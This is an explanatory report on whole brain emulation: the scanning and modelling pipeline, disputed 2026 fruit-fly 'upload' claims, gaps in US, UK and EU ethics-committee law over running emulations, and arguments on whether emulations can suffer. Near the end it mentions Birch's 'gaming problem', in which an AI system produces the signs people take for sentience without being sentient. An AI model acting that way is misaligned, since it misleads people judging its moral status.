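# Ethics-committee approval for digital minds made from human brains: who can authorise the experiment, and on what grounds

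## What is the experiment, and what does an ethics committee do?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a brain into a computer. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain and use the scan to build a model so detailed that running it might reproduce that person's mind. Nobody has done this with a human brain, but laboratories and at least one company are working towards it. If they succeed, somebody will have to decide whether the first run may go ahead.

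For research on people, that decision normally goes through an ethics committee, a group that reads a study's written plan (the protocol) before the study starts and approves or refuses it. Americans call this group an institutional review board (IRB), and the British call it a research ethics committee. Whether such a committee could lawfully approve running an emulated human brain, and whether it would be right to, depends a good deal on exactly what the researchers are asking to do.

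In this report, the donor is the person whose brain is scanned. The emulation is the running model, considered as a possible mind. If researchers start several emulations from one scan, each is a copy.

### From a brain to a running model

The process has four steps: preserve, scan, reconstruct, run.

Preservation has to start quickly because brain tissue deteriorates once blood stops circulating. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving people after death (McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues, 2024), describes two main methods. In cryopreservation, a team fills the brain with chemicals that stop ice from forming, then cools it to very low temperatures. In chemical fixation, the team pumps in formaldehyde or a similar compound, which locks the proteins together. This preserves the fine anatomy very well but alters the chemistry. Some teams do both. Nobody can reverse either procedure today.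 In every jurisdiction that McKenzie and colleagues know of, the team must wait until a health professional has pronounced legal death, so the first step is done to a dead body.

For the scan, technicians cut the fixed brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope, which is sharp enough to show single synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Slicing destroys the brain, so the scan cannot be repeated. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, estimates that scanning a human brain this way would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The images would still show little about the molecules that set the strength of each synapse. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope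 can show synapses and labelled proteins together, and it may provide some of this missing information.

Reconstruction turns the images into a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

To run the model, programmers give every neuron an equation and let signals pass along the wiring. In the simplest version, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, the cell adds up its inputs, steadily leaks a little charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed versions track the ion channels in the cell membrane or let synapses strengthen and weaken with use, as they do in learning. The model also needs a real or virtual body so that it has something to sense and move.

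A wiring diagram leaves many of the model's numbers undetermined. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore add a stage before the other four, in which researchers record the activity of the living brain. Researchers use the recordings to help set the missing numbers and later to check the finished model. The recordings can't be made after the donor has died.

### An emulation is more than a good imitation

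Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as something that gives the same outputs as the original by any means, and an emulation as something that gives the same outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may write just like the diarist. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none.

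The words "at a chosen level" matter because nobody knows which level is enough. Modelling neurons and synapses may be sufficient, or the model may also need hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as an open empirical question, which seems right, so two honest experts could disagree about whether a given model counts as an emulation.

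Researchers also speak of a "digital twin" of the brain, which is a third kind of thing. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* uses the term for a model of one specific living person that researchers keep updating with new measurements, most of them far coarser than a synapse-level scan. A committee could easily see all three described as "computer modelling of the brain". A chatbot built on a dead woman's letters raises questions of privacy and taste, but a model that works the way her brain worked might be somebody, and talking to it would not settle which of the two the committee had approved.

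### How far the work has come

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. He called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The model covers over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, and its long-term goal is to emulate a human brain.

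Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and puts the neuron count nearer 140,000. Every 15 milliseconds, the program feeds events in a virtual world to the matching sensory neurons, updates a brain model that other scientists had published, reads a handful of output neurons, and moves a virtual body. The fly walks, cleans its antennae and eats. But the walking comes from controllers that engineers had trained beforehand to copy real flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron turns the body. Vision has almost no effect on what the fly does. The model does not learn, and Andregg concedes that it cannot form long-term memories.

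People inside the field objected quickly. The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the brain model acts as a switch for routines already stored in the body. It says a random generator wired to the same body could still produce something that looks like a fly. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, then ran a similar test. *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that her team successfully drove a virtual fly body with a network based on the connectome of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. Lifelike movement on a screen is therefore weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right.

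The underlying brain model deserves more credit than the video. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments, before anyone gave it a body. Andregg's "91% behavior accuracy" appears to be the same figure. If so, it measures how well the model predicts the feeding and grooming circuits, not how much the virtual animal behaves like a fly.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia research campus and others, as the largest brain map to date. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The data had been public since 2025. The map is better raw material than Eon had, because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, which carries the signals to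 the muscles that Eon had to guess at. Hobbyists soon had the map "playing" video games, and some onlookers worried that they were watching torture.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies", because a connectome records how many connections run between two neurons but not how strong they are, how long the signals take, or how each cell behaves electrically. Most of the demonstrations he could check also did not run a full loop from sensing to moving. He is surely right about the word "uploaded". He adds that virtual fly brains are not conscious, while Andregg holds that nobody knows what the fly's experience is. That dispute is harder to settle, and a later section covers it.

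Mapping of the human brain is far behind mapping of the fly brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, the largest piece of human brain mapped at synapse level was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and came from an epilepsy operation. Software found some 16,000 cells in it, and the original release included 104 that people had fully checked, at more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million years of full-time work. Better software has already greatly reduced the work of checking, so this figure isn't a forecast, but it shows that checking would have to take far less work to map a whole brain.

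Zanichelli and colleagues write that mapping the structure of a human brain would be an enormous task but is possible in principle, since a preserved brain can be stored for as long as the work takes. Recording every neuron in a living human brain, however, faces "insurmountable physical barriers" with current or near-future technology. Researchers would therefore have to infer most of a human emulation's behaviour from anatomy, using rules they have yet to learn from smaller animals.

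The nearest thing so far is a model from Fudan University in China with all 86 billion neurons, which ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by the leader of the 2025 survey, says the Fudan team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, at a resolution a million times coarser than a cell. The essay predicts the first human emulation "in the next few decades" and estimates that mapping a mouse brain would alone take about five years, longer than Eon allows for the entire mouse emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published two months after Eon's announcement, also estimates a few decades for humans, and three to eight years for a full emulation of a fly, which implies that Eon had not yet achieved one.

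A few decades is less comfortable than it sounds. A donor can sign a form and die this year, and the brain can wait.

### What ethics committees are for

Ethics committees exist because some researchers, left to judge their own studies, did terrible things. In 1947 the judges at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors set out a code for experiments on people that begins with voluntary consent. The US Public Health Service nevertheless continued a study, begun in 1932, of about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment long after penicillin had become standard. The study ended in 1972, after the press exposed it. Congress passed a law on research review two years later, and in 1979 a national commission published the Belmont Report, which still supplies most of the vocabulary of research ethics.

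A committee weighs three main things: whether participants have agreed freely, knowing what they are agreeing to; whether the risks to them are as low as possible and reasonable given the likely benefit; and whether participants are chosen fairly, or the researchers rely on prisoners, the poor, or whoever is least able to refuse. Each test depends on the committee being able to identify the person who bears the risk, but with an emulation the donor is dead and the being who might suffer does not exist yet.

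An American board has at least five members, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one person with no other tie to the institution. British committees also mix experts with lay members. Such a group might well include nobody who can judge the quality of a neuron model. American boards may call in outside experts, but these experts cannot vote. A committee can approve a protocol, demand changes, refuse it, or suspend a study that has gone wrong, but it mostly works from documents that the researchers wrote. Under US federal rules, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks, so an American board is not supposed to weigh the objection that an experiment will lead to a world full of copied people.

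### Five acts that may each need permission

"May we emulate this brain?" sounds like one question. It covers at least five acts:

1. Obtaining the brain. A team preserves it after death, or a brain bank hands over one that it already holds. The donor's wishes and the family's feelings are what is at stake.
2. Scanning it. This uses up the tissue and leaves a data file, which anyone with access can duplicate.
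3. Running the emulation. If an emulation can have experiences, this is the act that brings somebody into existence, before any experiment has begun.
4. Experimenting on it. The Allen Institute hopes that digital brains will let scientists test drugs and study diseases such as Alzheimer's. Testing a drug for a disease may mean giving the emulation the disease.
5. Pausing, copying or deleting it. No hospital can switch a volunteer off for the weekend or make a second one, so committees have little practice with this.

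Permission for one act does not settle whether the next is allowed. A brain bank's committee might approve the first two acts as routine tissue research, decades before anyone could attempt the third, and never be consulted again.

### The example protocol

A concrete case makes all this easier to argue about. The following study is invented, and no laboratory could carry it out today.

A competent adult donor signs a form agreeing to "research including computer modelling" and later dies. A laboratory obtains the preserved brain, scans it and reconstructs the wiring. The staff do 12 partial test runs on incomplete versions of the model to find and correct faults. They then start three copies from the same scan and run them at ten times normal speed for 30 days. At the end they stop all three and archive them, storing each copy's final state and deleting nothing.

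In 30 days on the laboratory's clock, each copy would live through 300 days, if it experiences anything at all. The three copies together would go through 900 days, almost two and a half years. The whole study could be over before a committee that meets monthly next met. The copies would run about 650 to 1,200 times as fast as the Fudan model, which is one measure of how far off the study is.

The protocol mentions no recordings from the donor's living brain. Without them, the laboratory would have to infer from anatomy how the neurons behave and would have little to check the result against. If a copy seemed distressed or confused, the staff might be unable to tell whether the donor's mind was reacting to its situation or the model was faulty.

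No committee can yet have reviewed a version of this study that was ready to run, because nobody has a scan of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution. It is unclear whether any committee has received an application for a preparatory step, such as preserving a brain with emulation as the stated purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues' survey is the fullest account of the science, but they deliberately leave out ethical and social questions.

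## Does any existing committee have authority over a running emulation?

Probably no existing committee has authority over a running emulation. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, various people, including some members of ethics committees, have a say over what happens to a dead donor's brain, but nearly all of that authority ends once the brain has become a data file. The rules were written for living patients, dead bodies, private records and laboratory animals, and a running emulation is not clearly any of these.

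### American rules protect "a living individual"

The Common Rule covers federally funded research on people in the United States. Sixteen departments and agencies, including Defense and Homeland Security, reissued this shared policy together in Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). As of June 2026, section 46.102 of the online text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, defined a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" either obtains information or tissue by intervening or interacting with the individual, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or tissue that identifies them.

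In the example protocol, the donor dies before the laboratory gets the brain. Research involving only dead people is not human subjects research under the Common Rule, as CITI Program's *What Protections Apply to Deceased Individuals in Research?* explains, though other laws and institutional policies may still apply. The Common Rule therefore doesn't require the laboratory to ask a board before obtaining and scanning the brain.

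The copies fit almost every part of the rule's definition of a human subject. "Intervention" includes manipulating a subject's environment for research purposes, and the laboratory would control everything a copy saw and heard. "Interaction" includes communication, so it would cover a staff member typing a message to a copy. The main obstacle is the word "living", which the rule never defines.

The word "living" in the rule probably doesn't cover an emulation, because in ordinary use a living thing is an organism. Congress has also provided that "individual", in federal laws and regulations, includes every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. That provision adds to the word's meaning without limiting it, so it doesn't strictly exclude an emulation, but it gives a fair idea of what Congress had in mind. A board member could still argue that "living" ought to cover a copy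 that can think, remember and suffer, since the rule exists to protect whoever bears the risks of research, and the agencies had no reason to consider a person without a body when they first adopted it in 1991. That is a decent argument about what the rule should cover, but a weak reading of what it does cover.

Under section 46.101(c), the head of the federal department or agency, not the board, has final judgment on whether the rule covers an activity, and that judgment must be consistent with the Belmont Report. Section 46.101(d) also lets the same official impose some or all of the rule's requirements on research that the agency conducts, funds or regulates but that the rule would not otherwise cover. The Secretary of Health and Human Services could therefore require board review of any emulation work the department pays for, without waiting for Congress or deciding whether a copy is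 alive. This is probably the quickest way to give an existing American committee authority over an emulation, though nobody appears to have used it for that.

### Living people can bring a board in

Recording the donor's brain activity before death would be research on a living individual, so a board would have to review it. The example protocol leaves out these recordings and so does not require review. This is perverse, because leaving them out makes the experiment worse.

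Even with the recordings, the board's power would be limited. Under section 46.111 it weighs "risks to subjects", and the subject would be the donor. What happens to three copies years after the donor's death isn't a risk to the donor in any obvious sense. The board could still refuse approval unless the researchers told the donor about the planned emulation.

A committee may also have authority because the donor's memories contain private information about relatives and friends. If a copy tells the staff about a miscarriage that the donor's daughter confided to her father, the researchers hold private information about a living woman who never agreed to take part. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018), a paper on how to choose the first person to upload, points out that everyone close to the donor would lose their privacy too, and suggests extending informed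 consent to them. In a similar case in 2000, US federal officials suspended research at Virginia Commonwealth University after a father objected to a questionnaire that asked his adult daughter about his health. The officials treated relatives in his position as possible human subjects.

I would not be enough, though, to show that relatives appear somewhere in the file.

Research using private information or tissue falls under the Common Rule only if the material is identifiable, and information is identifiable if the researcher can readily ascertain whose it is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Nobody today can identify a person from a map of synapses, so a raw scan with the label removed might pass as anonymous, but an emulation that can say who it is could not. The agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and may list technologies that produce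 identifiable information, so they could add synapse-level scanning. But these rules give a board control only over what researchers learn about living people, so they would do little to restrict a laboratory that never asked a copy about other people.

HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, protects a donor's health information for 50 years after death. But it binds only health care providers, health plans, clearinghouses and the firms that work for them, according to National Law Review's *HIPAA Privacy Final Rule Changes*, and a scanning laboratory may be none of these. Even a hospital may release a dead patient's records for research without a board's approval if the researcher affirms that the study concerns only the dead and needs the records. HHS, the health department, issued a revised privacy rule in November 2026, but none of the main changes listed in National Law Review's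 *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination of Care* (2026) concerns the dead.

### Private money and simulated drugs

The Common Rule applies to research that the federal government funds or regulates. A company that takes no federal funds usually needs a review board's approval only if it is testing something the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, such as a drug or a medical device.

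FDA rules probably do not cover a running emulation, even when it is used for drug testing, one of the main reasons people give for wanting digital brains. The agency defines a human subject as an individual who takes part in research by receiving the test product or serving as a control, and who may be a healthy human or a patient. The definition omits the word "living", but a laboratory that "gives" a copy an Alzheimer's drug would be changing numbers in a model. Nobody would receive the product, and calling the copy a healthy human would stretch the definition.

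A federal adviser calls studies outside both sets of rules "unregulated research", according to JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*. State law and the policies of the institution where the work takes place still apply to these studies. Some states go further than the federal government. Maryland, for example, applies the federal rules to all research on human subjects, whoever pays for it, presumably including the requirement that a subject be "living".

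A university could require its board to review emulations. A start-up could promise to consult an independent board, but it could stop the first time it disliked the board's answer.

### Who can overrule whom

Where the Common Rule applies, a board's refusal is hard to bypass. At a properly constituted meeting, approval requires a majority of the members present. Under the faster procedure for low-risk studies, a single reviewer may approve a study but not refuse it. If the board refuses, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond.

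Under section 46.112, a university's officials may veto an emulation study that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". eCFR's *Review by institution* contains the same rule for research that the FDA regulates.

This protects people well, but only in research that the rule covers. Suppose a university sends the example protocol to its board as a courtesy, and the board refuses. If the study has no living human subject, section 46.112 does not apply, and the university's officials may go ahead. Their own policy might forbid it, but they can usually change that policy. The board's power to suspend a study has the same weakness. Section 46.113 lets a board halt research that breaks its conditions or has led to "unexpected serious harm to subjects". Even severe suffering in a copy would not meet the second ground unless the copy counted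 as a subject.

Under section 46.101(i), agency heads may waive some or all of the rule that the boards apply, for particular studies or classes of study, unless another law forbids it. The alternative procedures must be consistent with the Belmont Report. The agency must also give advance notice, normally publish it, and explain why the waiver is appropriate. HHS's *Secretarial Waivers* lists notices from 1982 to 2003, dealing with cost-sharing experiments in Medicaid, emergency research without consent, and epidemiological studies of prisoners. Going by that list, the department has used the power rarely and for fairly narrow purposes. A waiver would matter for emulation only if the rule covered some part of the study, as it would cover recordings from a living donor.

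The national-security exclusion is looser. Under the rule, "authorized operational activities (as determined by each agency)" that support intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national-security missions do not count as research. UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* groups this exclusion with those for public health surveillance and criminal investigation, which also cover government work. The exclusion doesn't exempt all military or intelligence research. The Defense Department has adopted the Common Rule, and the CIA complies without having adopted it by regulation, according to Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site. But because each agency decides what is operational, an agency that ran a copy of a dead officer to find out what he had known could call that an operation, and no board would review it.

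### Committees for research on the dead

Research on dead people falls outside the Common Rule, and some American institutions have filled part of the gap themselves. The University of Pittsburgh set up its Committee for Oversight of Research and Clinical Training Involving Decedents (CORID) in the early 2000s. It reviews proposals to use dead bodies, including those of patients declared dead by brain criteria. Its authority comes from university policy.

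A committee that oversees research on the dead is better placed than an ordinary board to review obtaining and scanning a brain, because it is used to asking whether the dead person would have wanted this and whether the family knows. Its authority over later acts, such as running the emulation, would depend on how the university read its remit. Somebody could argue that running a model of a dead woman's brain is still research involving her. I think it is hard to judge that argument without first deciding what the copy is, because the committee would be protecting the woman who died, and the copy is not dead if it is anybody at all.

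Regulators have so far left other new kinds of brain research to existing committees. In 2021, a National Academies panel examined research on brain organoids, which are small clumps of human neural tissue grown in a dish, and on animals with transplanted human cells. It found that ethics boards and animal-care committees could handle the ethical concerns for now, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Facing Ethically Controversial Questions on Brain Research*. The panel also worried that scientists might use old, de-identified tissue for such work without the donors' specific consent, a concern that applies with more force to a banked brain. But existing committees had a basis for overseeing this research because it involved human cells or animals, and an emulation contains no human cells and is not an animal.

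### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American oversight has been weakening. Molly Klote, who directed the federal Office for Human Research Protections, lost her job in July 2025 after six months. Defino (2025) reports in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that she had arranged for a new staff member to study parts of the Common Rule that she thought lacked evidence.

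*Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), an article in a newsletter hostile to the administration, reports that HHS is preparing to loosen the rule. Gill quotes a promise of "a more risk-based application" of the protections from an official agenda entry, and she expects the department to redefine "undue influence". HHS had not published a proposed text when she wrote in September 2026, so her account is best treated as an early warning.

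In March 2026, by contrast, the National Institutes of Health adopted the Common Rule's broader definition of "intervention", which brings more of the research it funds under registration and reporting requirements (SRA International, *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape*, 2026). None of these changes alters the word "living".

### Britain and the European Union

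British law regulates the use of brain tissue more strictly than American law but offers no more guidance on the emulation. The Human Tissue Act 2004 covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland has its own Act. Anyone who stores or uses a dead person's tissue for research needs consent. If the donor made no decision before death, a representative the donor nominated or a close relative may decide. Using the tissue without consent is a crime that carries up to three years in prison.

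The premises that store the tissue also need a licence from the Human Tissue Authority, the public regulator, unless a recognised ethics committee has approved the specific project. A brain bank can get general approval from an ethics committee to supply tissue for a range of studies. A laboratory that meets the bank's terms may then need no separate ethics application, so it could scan a brain donated under a consent form that agrees to "research including computer modelling".

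The Act applies to material that contains human cells. An electron-microscope image contains none, and the Authority treats images as outside the Act. The Act also protects genetic information by making it an offence, with some exceptions, to hold human tissue in order to analyse its DNA without consent. It has no similar provision for the wiring of a brain, which could reveal much more about a person than DNA does.

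National Health Service committees review research that recruits patients or uses their tissue or identifiable records, and universities run committees for much of the rest. Drug trials need ethics approval by law. Regulations in force since April 2026 combine that approval with the medicines regulator's, but they still define a participant as a person who takes the medicine or serves as a control. A private company that already had the scan could start the copies without asking any of these bodies.

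In the European Union, national law mostly governs research on dead people's tissue, and neither Sweden's law nor France's covers a computer model. Swedish law requires ethical review of physical interventions on a dead person, so a Swedish committee would probably have to approve removing the brain and perhaps slicing it. The same law defines a research subject as a living human being. In France, a team that wants to remove tissue from the dead for science must first send its protocol to the national biomedicine agency, and the research minister can forbid the work.

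Data protection law also offers limited protection after a person dies. British law defines personal data as relating to an identifiable living individual, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover dead people's data, but member states may make their own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, and Spain lets heirs request access to the data or its deletion.

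Living relatives keep their rights in both systems. If a copy's memories count as personal data about the donor's widow, a data protection authority could order the laboratory to stop processing them, which might mean stopping the copy. This is perhaps the only power that any European public body now has over a running emulation, and the authority would be using it to protect the widow rather than the copy.

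The EU's AI Act doesn't give any committee authority over a running emulation either. It exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research, and it is meant to protect people from AI systems.

Animal-research law deals with beings that can suffer but cannot consent, but it does not cover emulated humans. British law protects living vertebrates "other than man" and living cephalopods, such as octopuses. The EU directive covers live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods. An emulated human is neither alive in the ordinary sense nor non-human.

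An emulated mouse would not qualify either, and Eon plans to build one first. The American Animal Welfare Act covers some animals "live or dead", but it excludes mice bred for research. So there may be no committee with a duty to consider the first emulated mammal.

### Would the Declaration of Helsinki cover an emulation?

The Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known international statement of medical research ethics. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted it in 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. Under the declaration, a research ethics committee must approve a study before it starts and may suspend it later. The revised version also requires researchers to register all research involving human subjects, as SRA International notes. The declaration isn't a treaty, and it binds researchers only where a national law, funder, employer or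 journal requires them to follow it.

Feygin and colleagues argue that the Declaration of Helsinki already covers emulation. They quote an older version, which applied to medical research on human subjects, "including research on identifiable human material and data". They write that this clearly covers research into uploading a volunteer, and arguably covers research on the resulting emulation, since the emulation would be identifiable human data. The 2024 revision changed "subjects" to "participants" and "research on" to research "using", but it still includes identifiable human material or data, which is the basis of their argument.

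The declaration arguably covers an emulation, which would certainly hold information about an identifiable human being. Its statement of scope does not include the word "living", so the donor's death does not immediately rule out coverage, whereas it does under the Common Rule. However, the declaration is limited to medical research, and a company could try to describe its run as software engineering. A laboratory testing treatments for Alzheimer's disease would find that description harder to defend.

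Even if the argument succeeds, rules about identifiable data protect only the donor, the person whom the data describe. Researchers must keep the data confidential and get the donor's consent to store and reuse it. Where getting consent is impracticable, a committee must approve the reuse. If the donor had consented and nobody leaked the results, a laboratory could frighten a copy for 300 subjective days without breaching any of these duties.

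Treating the copy as data could even make things worse for it. When people withdraw consent to the use of their data, the natural remedy is to delete it. If a donor's family won the right to withdraw consent on the donor's behalf, they might be asking a laboratory to destroy someone.

A committee that received the protocol because of the data would still read all of it, and its members could hardly ignore a plan to make a possible person miserable. The argument about data might therefore at least bring the study before a committee, which the Common Rule does not do. But the declaration's duties about risk and burden mostly concern participants. A copy would benefit from them directly only if it were a participant, and in that case the argument about data would be unnecessary.

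Feygin and colleagues seem to sense that "data" is the wrong category for an emulation. They ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that refused to go on working, and whether a contract the donor signed would bind it. These questions don't arise for ordinary data. Their argument protects the donor, but at most it supports considering the emulation's interests.

### Who must approve each act in the example protocol

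The table applies current law to the example protocol. It assumes that the researchers collected nothing from the donor before death and that no agency head has extended the Common Rule to emulations. In the United States, state anatomical gift law governs how researchers obtain the brain, and it allows a donor to leave a body or an organ to research. "Nobody" in the table means that no law requires approval from an ethics committee or public authority for the sake of the donor or the copy, though an institution's own policy may require it.

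| Act | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the brain | The donor, or the family if the donor made no decision. No ethics committee under federal law | The donor, or a representative or relative, plus a Human Tissue Authority licence or ethics committee approval for storage | Depends on the country. Sweden requires ethical review, and France requires notice to the biomedicine agency |
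| Scanning it | Nobody beyond the original gift. A committee such as Pittsburgh's may review it under university policy | The same consent, and the same licence or committee approval, while the tissue lasts | Depends on the country. A Swedish committee would probably have to approve it |
| Running the emulation (12 partial test runs, then three copies) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Experimenting on the copies for 30 days | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
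| Pausing, copying, archiving or deleting | Nobody | Nobody, though the data regulator could step in for living relatives | Nobody, though a data regulator could step in for living relatives |

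## Should a committee assume that the emulation can suffer?

A laboratory could legally start the 12 test runs and the three copies without asking anybody. If it asks a committee anyway, the members have to weigh the risks to participants against the likely benefit, which requires a view on whether an emulation is somebody who can be harmed. Nobody can prove whether it can suffer, but there is a serious argument that it can, so the members should assume that it can when they decide whether its welfare needs protecting. How much they should give up to protect it is harder to say, and depends partly on how likely it is that the emulation can suffer.

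Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being must be sentient to suffer, but it doesn't need to be clever, to talk, or to reflect on what it feels.

### The argument that an emulation would have the donor's mind

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's mental states, including pain, depend only on how the parts of the brain affect one another and respond to the senses. What the parts are made of doesn't matter, as long as they do the same jobs.
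2. A faithful emulation reproduces all of those relations.
3. So a faithful emulation has the donor's mental capacities, including the capacity to suffer.

The first premise, which philosophers call functionalism, is most convincing for beliefs. In *Everything and More*, a sceptical paper about brain emulation, Mandelbaum (2022) points out that a state would hardly count as a belief if perception never caused it, it never combined with desires to produce behaviour, and it played no part in reasoning. If a state does have all of these roles, it is hard to see why it should matter whether it occurs in neurons or silicon chips.

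Two of the three main theories of consciousness that Mandelbaum discusses are also functionalist. On the higher-order thought theory, a feeling becomes conscious when the person has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once, such as speech, reasoning and movement. A computer could in principle meet either condition.

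*What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2014) discusses a well-known thought experiment that also bears on the first premise. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that send and receive exactly the same signals. She behaves just as she did before, and when asked whether her toothache still hurts, she says yes. If electronic parts can't support feeling, either her pain vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, or it slowly faded while she went on sincerely complaining about it, and both seem very odd.

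This argument isn't a proof, because odd things are sometimes true. Also, the parts in the woman's head are physical devices, whereas an emulation is a program that calculates what such devices would do. Özkural concludes that a brain simulation would probably have experiences, but that they might differ significantly from a human's.

### Where the argument could fail

A digital emulation could not suffer if consciousness needs biological material. The philosopher Ned Block defends a theory of this kind, in which consciousness comes from the particular machinery of brains, perhaps from the way they convert signals between electrical and chemical forms. A program would only calculate what the chemicals do, as a weather simulation calculates rainfall without producing rain, so it might feel nothing.

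Block relies partly on a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters, for example three rows of four. When he asked for as many letters as possible from the whole grid, people could name only three or four. When he instead pointed out one row after the letters had disappeared, they could name three or four letters from that row alone, whichever row he chose. Block infers that people consciously saw all 12 letters but could get only a few into thought and speech. If Block is right, being conscious can't simply mean being available to the rest of the mind, and the global workspace theory is wrong.

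I don't think this establishes Block's biological theory, though. In one sense every letter was available, since people could have named it if Sperling had pointed to its row. And even if we experience more than we can report, the experience might depend on some other pattern of activity that a program could reproduce. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few live theories we have, but that is enough reason for a committee not to be certain that an emulation would feel anything.

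The second premise is false if the scan misses something that matters. A connectome leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which change how neurons behave without changing the wiring. Mandelbaum notes that these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse in the roundworm and can switch a whole circuit on or off. In people, drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome. Shores (2011) worries, in *Misbehaving Machines*, that the brain's continuous, noisy signals may matter more than supporters of emulation allow.

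The obvious reply is to add the missing detail to the model. In *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) see no fundamental reason why a simulation couldn't include enough of the brain's biophysics to behave indistinguishably from the original. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a future society of emulations, replies in his blog post *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that two of Mandelbaum's three main claims are true but long known, and that the third is false. People in the field certainly know already that wiring may not be enough.

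Mandelbaum anticipates that a functionalist can always reply that the organisation that matters lies below the level of neurons, perhaps among molecules. But emulation was attractive because engineers could copy a brain without fully understanding it, and each extra level of detail gives them more to measure and understand. Copying a brain molecule by molecule might never be feasible. So the reply preserves the second premise for an ideal emulation, but makes it less likely that the emulation the committee is considering is faithful enough.

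In the example protocol, the laboratory is likely to get some chemicals wrong, including those that govern mood and pain. This is a concern because a model that lacked the brain's own painkillers might feel more pain than the donor ever did, though it might also feel nothing.

### If a copy says that it hurts

Suppose a virtual door closes on a copy's virtual finger and the copy says "that hurts". How much this should worry the committee depends on how much more likely the copy is to say it if it is in pain than if it isn't.

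A sceptic might think there is a 5% chance that any emulation is conscious. She expects an accurate model of the donor to complain whether or not it feels anything, because the donor would have complained and the model copies whatever made the donor speak. If the chance of a complaint is 95% either way, hearing one should leave her estimate at 5%.

A functionalist thinks that an accurate model would be in pain, so his only doubt is whether the model is accurate. Say that an accurate model would complain 95% of the time, while a broken one, which mostly twitches or produces gibberish, would complain 5% of the time. If he starts at 50%, then after the complaint he should believe that the copy is in pain with probability

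(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

These figures are invented, but the disagreement is real. More complaints won't settle it, because they bring the functionalist closer to certainty without changing the sceptic's view.

Mandelbaum gives sceptics one possible reason to take the copy's behaviour more seriously. He doubts that anything could have desires or motivation without feeling, and he argues that emulations without motivation would do nothing on their own. If he is right, a copy's repeated attempts to escape would be evidence that it feels. But the model's neurons would fire according to their equations whether or not the copy felt anything, so it is hard to see why an unfeeling copy would do nothing.

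Signs of sentience can also mislead because of what Birch calls the gaming problem. Once designers or an AI system have learned what people count as signs of sentience, they can produce those signs even if the system isn't sentient. A chatbot's training data includes many human descriptions of pain, so its complaints are weak evidence that it suffers. An emulation's complaints should be better evidence, because they come from a copy of the circuits that produced the donor's words.

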